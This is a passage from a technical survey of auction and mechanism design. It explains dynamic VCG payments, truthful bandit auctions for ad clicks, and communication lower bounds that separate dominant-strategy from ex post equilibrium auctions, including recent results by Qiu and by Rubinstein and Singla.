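*Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017) illustrates the payments with an item that the auctioneer can sell today or tomorrow. Suppose it is worth 60 to Alice on either day. Bob will learn tomorrow whether it is worth 100 or 0 to him, with equal probability, and the discount factor is $\delta=0.9$. Selling today yields at most 60, while waiting yields $0.9\times(50+30)=72$, so the auctioneer waits. Each bidder pays today for the delay they cause the other. Without Alice, Bob would get the item today, at an average value of 50. Waiting reduces this to 45, so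 Alice pays 5. Without Bob, Alice would get the item today. Waiting reduces its value to her from 60 to 54, so Bob pays 6. If Bob values the item at 100 tomorrow, he buys it for another 60. Otherwise, Alice gets it and pays nothing more.

Alice's expected profit is $-5+0.9\times 30=22$, which equals the total welfare of 72 minus the 50 that Bob would get without her. The same relation holds for every bidder from any point on, whatever anyone said earlier, if the others are honest from then on. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium after every history, by the same reasoning as for one-round VCG payments.

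Truthfulness is not a dominant strategy, because Bob's report tomorrow can depend on what Alice says today. If she says 62 instead of the true 60, the auctioneer still waits and she still pays 5. But Bob may plan to claim 100 tomorrow if she has said 60, and 0 if she has said 62. Then she loses 5 by being honest and makes $-5+54=49$ by lying.

Hiding Alice's report from Bob would stop this threat but would not make honesty dominant. Suppose Bob will claim 100 tomorrow whatever happens. An honest Alice again loses 5. If she claims 90 today, the auctioneer sells her the item at once for 50, and she makes 10. When she reports honestly, the auctioneer waits because he expects Bob's report to follow the stated odds, but Bob's dishonesty makes that forecast wrong. The one-round VCG auction involves no forecast, so sealing the bids is enough to make honesty dominant there.

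The auctioneer also needs to know how each bidder's value is likely to change. In one application, he repeatedly leases out a licence, and a bidder learns more about its value only while she holds it. He may lease it to someone whose current estimate is not the highest, because she could discover that it is worth much more to her than she estimates. With two bidders, the winner pays the other's current estimate. Her price stays the same for as long as she keeps winning, whatever she learns about the licence's value to her.

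### Auctions that learn click rates

In an advertising auction, a search engine shows an ad with each search and charges the advertiser for each click. Alice knows what a click is worth to her, but nobody knows how often users will click on her ad, so the search engine has to learn this by showing the ad. In *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008) measure an auction by its regret, the welfare it loses compared with always showing the best ad. If advertisers are honest, the search engine faces the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Good methods keep the regret over $T$ searches to order $T^{1/2}$.

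Each advertiser submits one sealed bid at the start, so advertisers can't threaten each other. As in the ice-cream auction, Alice should pay for each extra click the lowest bid that would have won her that click, but the auctioneer may be unable to find out what that bid is.

Suppose there are two searches, and Alice bids 10 per click and Bob bids 6. The auctioneer shows the higher bidder's ad in the first search. If that ad is Alice's, he shows it again in the second. If it is Bob's, he shows it again only if the first user clicked on it, and otherwise shows Alice's. With these bids, Alice's ad appears in both searches. Suppose both users click on it. If Alice had bid less than 6, Bob's ad would have appeared first.

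- If the first user would have clicked on Bob's ad, Alice would have got no clicks with a low bid, so she owes 6 for each of her two clicks, or 12.
- If not, she would have got the second click anyway, so she owes only 6.

Since the first user never saw Bob's ad, the auctioneer can't tell which payment is right. Babaioff and colleagues prove that a deterministic truthful auction must essentially separate learning from selling. The auctioneer has to ignore the bids when he chooses ads for the searches he learns from, and he can't use what he observes in the other searches to decide which ads to show.

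This separation increases regret. Suppose the auctioneer shows the ads in turn for the first $N$ of $T$ searches, free of charge, and then sells the remaining searches using the estimated click rates. The learning phase adds regret of order $N$. The estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt N$, which can add that much regret in each later search, or about $T/\sqrt N$ in total. The sum is smallest when $N$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, and the regret is then of the same order. For a million searches, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $T^{1/2}$ is 1,000. Babaioff and colleagues prove that no deterministic truthful auction does substantially better than $T^{2/3}$. Devanur and Kakade found the same gap for revenue, compared with a second-price auction run with known click rates. *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* (2010) extends the lower bound to pages with several ads. In its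 simulations of a simple auction of this kind, the regret was about $\tfrac{17}{3}T^{2/3}$ in the worst case and $\tfrac13T^{2/3}$ on average.

The lower bound assumes that the auctioneer uses no lottery, that honesty must be best for every pattern of clicks, and that an advertiser without clicks pays nothing. With three or more advertisers, it also assumes that a change in Alice's bid never moves a search from Bob's ad to Carol's. The bound is for the worst possible click rates, where two ads differ by an amount that shrinks as $T$ grows. Narahari and colleagues (2017), in *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret*, ignore losses from ads within a fixed distance of the best one. By this more lenient measure, their deterministic auction has regret of order $\log T$, and honesty is still a dominant strategy.

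Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins later used a lottery to bring the loss back to order $T^{1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. Alice pays her full bid for every click. But with a small probability, say 1%, the auctioneer secretly replaces her bid with a random lower one, drawn almost uniformly, and refunds 100 times her original bid for each click she still gets. In the example, the replacement is below 6 about 60% of the time, and the auctioneer then actually shows Bob's ad first and sees whether the user clicks. On average, Alice pays about 12 if the user would have clicked on Bob's ad and about 6 if not, as she should. Because the auctioneer uses her original bid 99% of the time, he can apply a good learning method with little extra loss, as long as the method never gives a higher bid fewer clicks. However, the auction is not universally dominant-strategy truthful, because honesty is best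 only on average over the lottery. In 99 runs out of 100, Alice pays her own bid and would have done better with a lower one that won the same clicks.

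## The communication needed to allocate efficiently with dominant strategies

If all the bidders are present from the start and know their values, the one-round auction of the revelation principle is always safe from threats, but it may take exponentially more communication than an auction with several rounds. An auction with a few rounds and dominant strategies often cannot keep its messages short if it must always reach the maximum welfare, because some bidder still has to disclose almost her whole valuation in her first message.

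### Committing to a rival's price

Suppose two identical units are for sale, and the bidders have these values:

| | One unit | Two units |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 or 8 | 10 |
| Bob | 9 | 10 or 12 |

Giving each bidder one unit is efficient whichever values they have. With VCG payments, each bidder then pays what a second unit would have added to the other's value. Bob pays 4 if Alice values one unit at 6, and 2 if she values it at 8. Alice pays 1 or 3, depending on Bob's values.

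Suppose Bob reports first. Alice can plan to say 6 if he says 10, and 8 if he says 12. If Bob's true values are 9 and 10, he earns $9-4=5$ by honestly saying 10 and $9-2=7$ by falsely saying 12. Carrying out this plan doesn't reduce Alice's payoff, because her answer affects only Bob's charge. To remove the threat, she must reveal whether her first unit is worth 6 or 8 by the time Bob sends his message. The same reasoning applies to Bob's answer and Alice's charge, so they must report simultaneously.

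In this example, that requires no extra communication, because each bidder sends one bit either way. With more units it does, because Alice has to commit before she knows how many Bob will get.

Suppose there are four units. Alice values the first at 100, the second at 12 or 13, the third at 8 or 9, and the fourth at 1. Bob has one of the valuations below, where $x$ is either ½ or 1.

| Bob's values for successive units | Units for Alice and Bob | Bob's charge |
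|---|---|---|
| 100, 5, 5, $x$ | 3 and 1 | 1 |
| 100, 15, 5, $x$ | 2 and 2 | 9 or 10 |
| 100, 15, 15, $x$ | 1 and 3 | 21, 22 or 23 |

Suppose Alice's first message depends on her valuation. In each row she gets the same number of units whatever she says, and her charge includes $x$. One outcome must have one price, so Bob has to reveal $x$ in the first round; otherwise he could use it to reward or punish her. In each row, Bob then has two different first messages that give him the same number of units, so Alice's first message must fix his charge in every row. The charge for two units reveals the value of her third unit, and, given that value, the charge for three units reveals the value of her second. She therefore discloses everything, although the auctioneer will use only one of these charges.

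This small example needs less communication if Bob speaks first. He names his row, and then Alice reports the one charge that matters while Bob reports $x$. Honesty is dominant here. For instance, if Bob's row is the last one, he makes at least 107 by naming it and at most 106 by naming another. Dobzinski and colleagues rule this out by letting either bidder have either kind of valuation, and by including valuations on very different scales. The first bidder to send a message that depends on her valuation may then have to disclose nearly all of it in that message.

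### Identical units and gross substitutes

This argument gives lower bounds in two settings where honest bidders can find the best allocation quickly. Both bounds hold even with only two bidders, assuming that messages are public and that a bidder who gets nothing pays nothing.

When there are $m$ identical units, each worth no more than the one before, the halving procedure gives an ex post equilibrium using a number of bits polynomial in $\log m$. Any dominant-strategy auction that always finds the best split needs on the order of $m\log m$ bits. In the proof, the value of a given number of units takes on the order of $\log m$ bits to write down, so a one-round auction in which bidders report their value for every number of units also uses about $m\log m$ bits. Extra rounds can therefore save at most a constant factor.

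The proof derives the bound by counting Alice's possible valuations. Almost every unit can have any of $m+1$ values for her, independently of the others, which gives $2(m+1)^{m-2}$ valuations. The combination of her first message and a few extra numbers must be different for each one. For a million units, this takes about 20 million bits, while the halving procedure would handle the same valuations with about 15,000 bits.

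The theorem does not assume VCG payments. If the allocation is always efficient, any payment rule has to charge almost the same as VCG, so choosing another rule does not reduce the information needed. Suppose Alice values one unit at 6 and two at 10, and Bob wants only one. If a unit is worth 4.01 to Bob, he has to get it, so its price is at most 4.01. If it is worth 3.99 to him, Alice has to get both, so the price is at least 3.99. The proof applies this reasoning to every number of units.

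For $m$ different items and gross-substitutes valuations, allocating efficiently takes a number of bits polynomial in $m$ in ex post equilibrium, but exponential in $m$ with dominant strategies. In the hard cases, Alice and Bob each have a favourite item that always goes to them. Bob's value for Alice's favourite is either 0 or ½, which cannot change the allocation but affects her charge, so it plays the role of $x$. Bob's valuation of the other items is additive, with a high value for each item in one set and a low value for each of the rest. He gets exactly the items in that set, whichever of the possible valuations Alice has. The set could be any of the $2^{m-2}$ subsets of these items, so Alice's first message has to fix Bob's charge for every subset. Anyone who knows these charges can work out her valuation. Describing a gross-substitutes valuation takes exponentially many bits, so her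 first message must be exponentially long.

In these cases, the threatened bidder is additive, the simplest kind of bidder. If both bidders were additive, separate sealed auctions would solve the problem with little communication. Much more communication is needed here because the bidder who could make the threat has a valuation that takes exponentially many bits to describe.

With a single item, a valuation is one number. *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2007) studies single-item auctions that limit how many bits each bidder may send. In this setting, dominant strategies require no extra communication. Suppose Alice and Bob may send one bit each, and their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Alice says whether her value exceeds 1/3, and Bob says whether his exceeds 2/3. If only Alice says yes, she gets the item for 1/3. Otherwise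 Bob gets it, for 2/3 if both said yes and for nothing if Alice said no. Honesty is a dominant strategy, and the average welfare is 0.648, compared with 0.667 if the bidders could report their exact values. No auction with one simultaneous bit per bidder does better, even if the bidders follow instructions regardless of their own profit. Blumrosen and colleagues also show that communicating over several rounds helps little. Whatever $n$ bidders achieve that way, they can also achieve in one round with messages $n$ times as long.

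### The first proof of an exponential gap

A year earlier, Rubinstein and colleagues had found an exponential gap in communication between ex post equilibrium and dominant strategies, in an auction designed to show it. The gap cannot be larger than exponential, because any protocol has a one-round version that is at most exponentially longer.

The construction starts with one group of $m$ items, which the auctioneer always divides equally between Alice and Bob. Alice cares about only one way of splitting the group into two halves. One of these halves is worth 4 to her and the other is worth 1, while any half from a different split is worth nothing to her. For each possible split, Bob values one half at 5 and the other at 0. The best allocation uses Alice's split and gives Bob the half he values.

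There is an auction for this case with short messages and dominant strategies. Alice names her split without saying which half she prefers, and Bob picks a half. He may pick the half she prefers, but she still gets something worth 1. If she named a different split, she would get nothing of value.

With two such groups, the same procedure fails. Suppose Alice names a split for each group, and Bob plans to respond like this:

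| Alice's report | What Bob leaves her | Her value |
|---|---|---|
| Both splits true | the worse half of each group | $1+1=2$ |
| First split true, second false | the better half of the first group | $4+0=4$ |

Handling the groups one after the other doesn't help, because Bob can base his choice in the second group on what Alice said about the first. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that any dominant-strategy auction that finds this allocation needs about $2^m$ bits, up to smaller factors, while order $m$ bits are enough for ex post equilibrium. With 20 items in each group, there are 92,378 ways to split a group. Alice can name her two splits with 34 bits, and Bob can answer with 2. Bob would need 184,756 bits to state his preference for every split in both groups in advance.

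The proof has to deal with designs that begin with harmless questions. For example, the auctioneer might ask Bob about one split in each group and then ask Alice whether those two splits are hers. Bob has already committed himself on them, so he can't punish her for saying yes. But a short auction can settle only a small fraction of the possible cases this way.

Rubinstein and colleagues prevent a designer from using payments to discourage lying by adding possible valuations under which Alice values nothing in a group, although the auctioneer still has to use a particular split that comes with her valuation. An Alice who values nothing in either group cares only about money. If her payment could still vary after she had spoken, Bob could use it to reward her for lying. Her payments must therefore be fixed before she says anything informative, so they can't serve as an incentive.

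Dobzinski and colleagues call this setting artificial. Few real bidders would want exactly two complementary halves of a group, or have an unrelated preference about every possible split. The auctioneer also has to break ties in an unusual way when Alice is indifferent. The later results for identical units and gross substitutes matter more to a designer because they concern ordinary kinds of bidders.

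Rubinstein and colleagues also show that even ex post equilibrium can require much more communication than computing the allocation alone. In another two-player example, choosing the outcome takes at most a constant times $\log n$ bits, but the payments that make honesty worthwhile depend on all $n$ bits of Bob's private information.

### When dominance costs two bidders almost nothing

An older result seems to suggest the opposite. In *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, Dobzinski shows that for two bidders with sufficiently rich valuations, any ex post equilibrium can become a dominant-strategy equilibrium with only a polynomial increase in communication.

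The proof counts the price lists that a bidder might face. By the taxation principle, Bob's valuation sets a list for Alice. Dobzinski defines the taxation complexity of an auction as the number of bits needed to say which list a bidder faces, out of all those that could occur. If the auction uses $c$ bits and honesty is an ex post equilibrium for every valuation in the class, then the taxation complexity is at most

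- $c$ for general or subadditive valuations,
- $m(c+1)$ for XOS valuations,
- $d\,m(c+1)$ for submodular valuations, where $d$ is the number of different prices on all the lists.

For general valuations, a slightly weaker bound of $c+1$ has a short proof when all prices are finite:

1. Add one bit at the end, in which Alice says whether she made a profit.
2. For each list that Bob might set, imagine an Alice who values every set at exactly its price on that list. When she faces that list, she makes no profit and says no.
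3. Suppose two different lists produced the same record of messages. Each bidder's messages depend only on her own valuation and on what she has heard, so swapping the two Alices would leave the record unchanged.
4. But some set has different prices on the two lists. After the swap, one of the Alices can buy it for less than it is worth to her, so she makes a profit and says yes. This contradicts step 3.
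5. Each list therefore has its own record, and there are at most $2^{c+1}$ records. ∎

A designer can use this bound to remove threats. First, Alice and Bob simultaneously name the price list that each one's valuation sets for the other. Then they run the original auction, and the auctioneer rejects any message that contradicts the sender's named list or earlier answers. Since neither bidder can change the list the other has named, honesty is dominant. For general valuations, each list takes at most $c$ bits to name, so the whole auction uses at most $3c$ bits.

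### Why the results do not conflict

The proof needs an Alice whose values equal the prices on her list. With general valuations such a bidder always exists, but with identical units of decreasing value she usually does not. In the example with four units, suppose Alice's units are worth 100, 12, 8 and 1. Bob's prices are then 1, 9, 21 and 121 for one, two, three and four units. A Bob with these values would gain 8 from a second unit, 12 from a third and 100 from a fourth, but bidders in this auction cannot value any unit more than the one before.

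For subadditive bidders, the same difficulty is easily solved by adding the same large amount to the value of every non-empty set. This makes the valuation subadditive without changing which sets are better bargains. In the last step, Alice then says whether her profit exceeds that amount. With identical units, this would raise only the value added by the first unit, and the later units would still add increasing amounts.

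For gross substitutes, there can be far more price lists than a short auction can distinguish. Dobzinski points out that under VCG, each of Bob's possible valuations gives Alice a different price list, and that there are doubly exponentially many such valuations even if all values are whole numbers from 1 to $m$. The auction can still find a best set for Alice without determining the whole list of prices she faces, because it only has to work for gross-substitutes bidders. The auction of Rubinstein and colleagues also has a narrow selection of possible valuations and very many price lists, so the equivalence doesn't apply there either.

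For richer classes of valuations, the equivalence does apply, but it offers no cheap way to maximize welfare. Even in ex post equilibrium, maximizing welfare for submodular bidders takes exponential communication, and the larger classes are at least as hard. For two bidders, the bits needed to find the best allocation and the payments compare as follows:

| Valuations | Ex post equilibrium | Dominant strategies |
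|---|---|---|
| Identical units of decreasing value | polynomial in $\log m$ | order $m\log m$ |
| Gross substitutes | polynomial in $m$ | exponential in $m$ |
| Submodular, XOS, subadditive or general | exponential in $m$ | exponential in $m$ |

The equivalence is more useful for auctions that aim for less than the maximum welfare. If a two-bidder auction has short messages and honesty is an ex post equilibrium for all subadditive valuations, the designer can achieve dominant strategies with about three times the communication. For submodular valuations, the designer first has to check how many different prices can occur. Dobzinski left open whether the factor $d$ is necessary.

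### Three bidders

With a third bidder, the equivalence fails even for general valuations. Dobzinski and colleagues prove this with a rule that gives away at most three items, $a$, $b$ and $c$, for free. Bob's value for $a$ identifies one of the sets containing half of all the items. Alice gets $a$ if that set is worth nothing to Charlie, the third bidder; otherwise nobody gets it. In the same way, Charlie's value for $b$ and Alice's valuation decide whether Bob gets $b$, and Alice's value for $c$ and Bob's valuation decide whether Charlie gets $c$.

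No honest bidder's report affects what she gets, so honesty is an ex post equilibrium. The bidders also communicate little, sending only 57 bits in total when there are 20 items. Each bidder names one of 184,756 sets, which takes 18 bits, and then answers one yes-or-no question about the set that another bidder has named.

But after the first round, Bob and Charlie can still decide whether Alice gets $a$, so they can plan to give it to her after one message and withhold it after another. To prevent this, Charlie would have to say in the first round which sets are worth nothing to him, before he knows which set Bob will name. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that any auction with dominant strategies needs exponentially many bits to carry out this rule, whatever payments it uses.

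The method for two bidders fails with three. The price list Alice faces depends on both Bob's and Charlie's valuations, so neither can name it in a first message. Dobzinski proves that the other bidders can always work out such a list together with a moderate amount of communication, if there are not too many possible lists and the price of any single set is easy to find. But they may need several public rounds, and whoever speaks first then reveals something before the price list she faces is settled.

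## How much welfare a dominant-strategy auction can guarantee with short messages

The lower bounds in the last section apply to auctions that must carry out a rule exactly, such as always finding the best allocation. An auction that only has to guarantee 99% of the maximum welfare, or half of it, might need far fewer bits. Whether it does depends mostly on the bidders' valuations and on whether the auction may use a lottery.

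### Selling identical units in lots

When units are identical and each is worth no more to a bidder than the one before, accepting a small loss of welfare removes almost all the extra communication that dominant-strategy truthfulness requires. In an auction designed by Dobzinski and colleagues, the auctioneer groups the units into lots. With $m$ units, $n$ bidders and an acceptable loss of a fraction $\varepsilon$, each lot holds $\varepsilon m/n^2$ units, rounded down, and any leftover units form one smaller lot. All bidders simultaneously report their values for every number of lots, with and without the smaller one. The auctioneer then chooses the allocation of whole lots with the highest total reported value and charges VCG payments, considering only allocations of whole lots. Because the auction has only one round, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

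Allocating whole lots instead of single units loses little welfare. In the best allocation of single units, some bidder, say Alice, gets at least $m/n$ of them. We can round everyone else's number up to whole lots and take the extra units from Alice. The others lose nothing. Alice gives up less than one lot to each of them, so at most $\varepsilon m/n$ units altogether, which is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of what she had. Since she gives up her least valuable units, she loses at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of her value.

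With a million units, two bidders and a loss of at most 1%, each lot holds 2,500 units, and each bidder reports 400 numbers instead of the million needed to give a value for every number of units. With ten bidders, each lot holds 100 units and each bidder reports 10,000 numbers. The number of values each bidder reports grows with the square of the number of bidders and doesn't depend on the number of units.

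### Different items

Selling the units in lots works because Alice can spare any 2,500 of them. If the items differ, the item she gives up may be the only one she wants.

For general valuations, the simplest safe auction is again the bundle sale, with an approximation ratio of at most $m$. If bidders were always honest, short messages would be enough for a ratio of order $\sqrt m$, but no better. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that if honesty has to be a dominant strategy, a deterministic auction (one without a lottery) needs exponentially long messages to achieve a ratio better than $m^{1-\varepsilon}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. With short messages, it can therefore hardly improve on the bundle sale. For example, with 10,000 items and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, short messages allow a ratio of about 100 if bidders are always honest, but no better than about 4,000 if the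 auction has to make honesty a dominant strategy.

The proof first shows that one round of short messages is not enough to find a good allocation, even if every bidder is honest. It then shows that threats make further rounds nearly useless.

### A bidder whom one round cannot find

Suppose there are 10,000 items, divided into a common pool of 100 and 99 private sets of 100. Each private set has its own group of 10,000 bidders, who care only about the items in that set and in the pool. The bidders in a group share a very long list of sets, each containing 100 of these 200 items. One entry on the list is the private set itself, and the others are random. For each entry, exactly one bidder in the group, chosen at random, wants it. A bidder's value is 1 if she gets all the items of some set she wants, and 0 otherwise.

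In every group, one special bidder wants the private set. If the auctioneer gives each special bidder her private set, welfare is 99. He has almost no other way to create value. Any other set on a list uses about half of the pool, and two such sets nearly always share an item, so he can satisfy at most one bidder with them.

A bidder can't tell which entry on her list is the private set. The auctioneer can work it out after hearing from several groups, because the pool is the part they all care about. If bidders were honest and there were a second round, he could then ask each group's members whether they want its private set, and each could answer with one bit.

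In a one-round auction the auctioneer can't ask, so each bidder would have to say in advance which entries she wants, and her list would grow exponentially with the size of the sets. With short messages, he can learn something useful about only a tiny fraction of the entries. Dobzinski and colleagues show that for all the others, whoever he picks has at most a 7 in 10,000 chance of being the special bidder. Over 99 groups, this adds up to at most about 0.07 special bidders on average. Counting the one bidder he may satisfy from the pool, he achieves a welfare of about 1 instead of 99.

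### How threats reduce many rounds to one

A multi-round auction could include the second question. But if honesty is dominant, the bidders' first messages must already contain the answer.

Suppose Alice is a special bidder, and any set she wants is worth 8 to her. Her honest first message is $x$, but it would be $y$ if her values were twice as high. When her rivals are honest, she gets her private set for 5, a profit of 3.

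1. With a value of 16, Alice could imitate the lower valuation and make 11. Honest play must then earn her at least 11 as well. So after $y$, if her rivals are honest, she gets a set that she wants for at most 5.
2. Suppose that after $x$ her rivals could still deny her every set that she wants. They could plan to do so after $x$, and to play honestly after $y$. With a value of 8, she would then make nothing by being honest and at least 3 by sending $y$.
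3. Honesty is dominant, so her rivals can't have this option. By the time she has sent $x$, the auction must guarantee her a set that she wants, whatever anyone does later.

The auctioneer can find such guarantees by checking the protocol tree, for each first message, for a valuation with which a bidder would send that message and be certain to get a set he wants. He can then stop after the first round and give each private set to a member of the group who has such a guarantee. Few other bidders can have a guarantee, because the other sets overlap. This gives a one-round algorithm whose ratio is nearly as good as the auction's, and the first half of the proof rules out such an algorithm unless its messages are exponentially long.

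The argument assumes that Alice makes a profit, because a bidder who pays exactly her value has no profit to lose if threatened. Dobzinski and colleagues add a tiny random amount to each bidder's values to make this case very unlikely.

It also assumes that Alice sends different messages for values of 8 and 16, and another threat ensures something close to this. Suppose Bob's first message depends on his valuation, while Alice's is the same whether her values are tiny or enormous compared with his. She could then plan to let him win after one of his messages and outbid him after the other. To prevent this, her first message has to reveal roughly how large her values are, so some doubling of her values must change it. Which doubling does this may differ between bidders, and there are about $\log m$ possibilities. The proof keeps only the bidders who share the most common one, which weakens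 the bound by a factor of about $\log m$.

### The bounds of 2026

Qiu removes this loss and extends the result to simpler valuations, in proofs for which he acknowledges the help of the language model GPT 5.6 Pro. Suppose an auction may use $2^\gamma$ bits, where $\gamma$ is between $\log m$ and $m$. If it is deterministic and honesty is a dominant strategy, its approximation ratio is at least of order

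- $m/\gamma$ for general valuations,
- $(m/\gamma)^{1/5}$ for XOS valuations,
- $(m/\gamma)^{1/7}$ for gross substitutes.

If the number of bits is polynomial in $m$, then $\gamma$ is of order $\log m$.

The first bound is tight, because Qiu and Weinberg (2024), in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, give a dominant-strategy auction that reaches order $m/\gamma$ by choosing the best allocation from a fixed range. Halving the ratio requires doubling $\gamma$, which squares the number of bits, for example from a million to a trillion.

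The third bound resolves a question Dobzinski and colleagues left open. When bidders have gross substitutes valuations, an auction with short messages can find the best allocation in ex post equilibrium, but a deterministic dominant-strategy auction with short messages can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best welfare as the number of items grows.

### A trophy and a few doubled values

Qiu avoids losing a factor of $\log m$ by adding an outcome with a value of its own. For XOS and gross-substitutes bidders, this outcome is winning one extra item, which I will call the trophy. For general valuations, it is winning all the items at once. The outcome's value is large enough to influence each bidder but small compared with the total welfare.

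Suppose Bob sends different first messages for two valuations. In the lower one, everything on sale is worth at most 3 to him in total, and the trophy accounts for most of that. In the higher one, the trophy alone is worth 10 to him. If Alice and the others have very low values, the auction must give Bob the trophy in either case to meet its welfare guarantee. With the lower valuation he pays at most 3, since honest bidders never lose money. If the trophy is worth a million to Alice, the auction must give it to her, and Bob makes no profit.

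If Alice's first message were the same for both of her valuations, she could plan to leave Bob the trophy after his first message and take it after his second. With a value of 10, Bob would then gain nothing by being honest and at least 7 by lying. So Alice's first message has to change somewhere as her value for the trophy rises. The construction raises this value in steps of $1/m$, so for any valuation of the other items, there are two trophy values one step apart for which she sends different first messages. The threat argument needs such a pair of valuations, and the trophy provides one for every bidder except possibly Bob, without changing her values for the other items.

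The next difficulty is that XOS and gross-substitutes bidders can't have all-or-nothing values. Suppose the 100 items in a private set are worth 1 each to the special bidder. If she is guaranteed some profit, she might still get only one of the items, so the auctioneer learns little from the guarantee. He needs to know that she is guaranteed a large part of the set's value.

Qiu's one-round algorithm therefore asks each bidder to double her value for a few random entries on her list before she sends her first message. The argument for the special bidder goes as follows:

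1. The list is so long that a short message can't reveal which entries she has doubled. Even if she has not doubled the private set, she very probably sends a message that she would also send with some valuation in which it is doubled.
2. Suppose that she gets 60 of the 100 items when everybody is honest. She pays at most 60, because honest bidders never lose money.
3. If the items were worth 2 each to her, she could imitate this and make at least $120-60=60$. Honest play with the doubled valuation must earn her at least as much.
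4. Now let the trophy's value rise until her first message changes. Just before the change, she still sends the original message and could make almost 60 by sending the new one instead. So the auction must guarantee her almost 60 after the original message, or her rivals could punish her for sending it.

The actual proof subtracts a little for items from the common pool. The auctioneer then awards each private set by lottery within its group, giving better odds to bidders whose messages are compatible with a larger guarantee. The guarantees in a group can't add up to much more than the available items are worth, so the special bidder has a good chance of winning.

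A wide gap remains between these bounds and the known auctions. For gross substitutes and XOS, the restricted one-round auctions described earlier reach a ratio of order $\sqrt m$, compared with $(m/\log m)^{1/5}$. A reduction to one-round algorithms may be unable to close this gap. Qiu points out that honest subadditive bidders can reach order $m^{1/3}$ in one round, so if the true answer is close to $\sqrt m$, proving it would require a different method.

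The bounds also have little bearing on auctions of a realistic size. The proof uses groups of at least 800 bidders, and each group has $(m/\gamma)^{1/7}$ bidders for gross substitutes and $(m/\gamma)^{1/5}$ for XOS. It therefore covers only auctions with more than $10^{20}$ items for gross substitutes and more than $10^{14}$ for XOS. Even for general valuations, it requires at least tens of millions of items. A better proof might reduce these numbers. The current result rules out any single recipe that works well for every number of items, but a good auction for 1,000 items could still exist.

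### What a lottery changes

A seller can do much better by using a lottery. For general valuations, Dobzinski and colleagues cite a 2006 auction by Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira that is a lottery over dominant-strategy auctions. With short messages, it reaches a ratio of order $\sqrt m$, the best possible even if bidders are honest. Requiring dominant strategies therefore removes nearly all of a deterministic auction's advantage over the bundle sale, but worsens a randomized auction's ratio by at most a constant factor. Nobody has proved a similar difference for ex post equilibrium, where a deterministic auction with short messages might also reach $\sqrt m$.

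The lower bounds don't carry over to lotteries because their proofs apply the welfare guarantee to particular combinations of values. For example, they rely on Bob getting the trophy whenever he values it far more than anyone else values anything. But a lottery may include an auction that gives the trophy to the wrong bidder, if other auctions in the lottery make up for the loss.

For XOS bidders, the price-learning auctions described earlier achieved a ratio of order $(\log\log m)^2$. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) reduces this to order $\log\log m$, answering a question from Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla. Its auction takes the bidders in random order and posts either a price for each item or a single price for the whole bundle. No bidder's report affects the prices she faces. For a million items, $\log\log m$ is about 4 and $\sqrt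 m$ is 1,000, although the hidden constants may differ greatly.

Rubinstein and Singla remove the remaining factor for a seller who has samples of the bidders' valuations. They assume that each bidder's valuation is drawn independently from her own unknown distribution. The seller then needs only about $\log\log m$ samples from each distribution to find posted prices that achieve nearly half of the best welfare on average. Earlier work by Dütting and colleagues used a number of samples polynomial in $m$.

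The method adjusts each item's price in simulated sales until the item sells about half the time. With few samples, this works better than pricing an item by its average contribution to welfare, because a few rare bidders with huge values can dominate the average without appearing in the data. When an item sells, it brings in revenue. When it doesn't, the bidder who would get it in the best allocation could have bought it, so she must have made a good profit in some other way or had little use for it. Revenue and bidders' profits together account for nearly half of the best possible welfare.

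### Two bidders and a lottery

But even a lottery can't come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Qiu proves this for two bidders with weighted matroid rank valuations, a special case of gross substitutes. Such a bidder can use only certain combinations of items, for instance at most one of each colour. Each item has a weight, and a set is worth the total weight of its heaviest usable combination. The usable combinations must form a matroid, which means that a usable combination stays usable when it loses an item, and that a smaller one can always be extended by some item from a larger one.

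For two such bidders, any universally dominant-strategy truthful auction that guarantees 0.9999 of the best welfare needs exponentially many bits. The reason is a conflict between welfare and honesty that appears only when bidders can make threats. Consider a block of 30 items, and suppose that one of two cases applies:

| | Value of the block to Alice | Value to Bob | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
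| Case 1 | 0 | 10 | Bob |
| Case 2 | 30 | 20 | Alice |

Bob should get the block only in the case where it is worth less to him. An ex post equilibrium can achieve this because Alice's valuation sets his price. With VCG payments, the block would cost him nothing in case 1 and 30 in case 2.

Suppose that Bob's first message reveals whether the block is worth 10 or 20 to him, but Alice's first message is the same in both cases. She can plan to continue as in case 1 if he says 10, and as in case 2 if he says 20. Bob then gets the block only by saying 10. Let $p$ be how much more he pays if he says 10 than if he says 20. Honesty is best for him only if $p\le 10$ when the block is worth 10 to him, and only if $p\ge 20$ when it is worth 20. No $p$ satisfies both conditions, so Alice has to say in her first message which case applies.

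Alice would need only one bit to specify the case for one block. But the construction has exponentially many overlapping blocks, and her valuation determines the case for each one separately. Bob cares about one block, and Alice doesn't know which, so her first message has to specify the case for nearly all of them. Computer scientists call this the INDEX problem. One person holds a long string of bits, another needs the bit at a position only he knows, and only the first may send a message. That message must be about as long as the string.

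Bob has to reveal at the start whether he values the block at 10 or 20 because there are two extra items, one of which Alice certainly wants. His value for that item rises with his value for the block, and so does the price she pays for it. If his first message didn't reveal his value for the block, he could use her price to reward or punish her.

The proof covers lotteries because it concerns average welfare over random valuations. If a lottery does well on average, at least one auction in it does too, and the argument applies to that auction. There are $2^{m/1600}$ possible blocks, which is about 1,000 for 16,000 items and more than $10^{18}$ for 100,000 items. So this bound also matters only for very large auctions.

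For two submodular bidders, a mixture of giveaways and second-price sales guarantees 0.618 of the best welfare. It is unknown whether a dominant-strategy auction with short messages can guarantee a fraction between 0.618 and 0.9999. Qiu also considers two honest bidders who communicate in a single round and whose items all have the same weight. Short messages are then enough for 0.771 of the best welfare, but not for any fixed fraction above 15/16.

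### The bounds side by side

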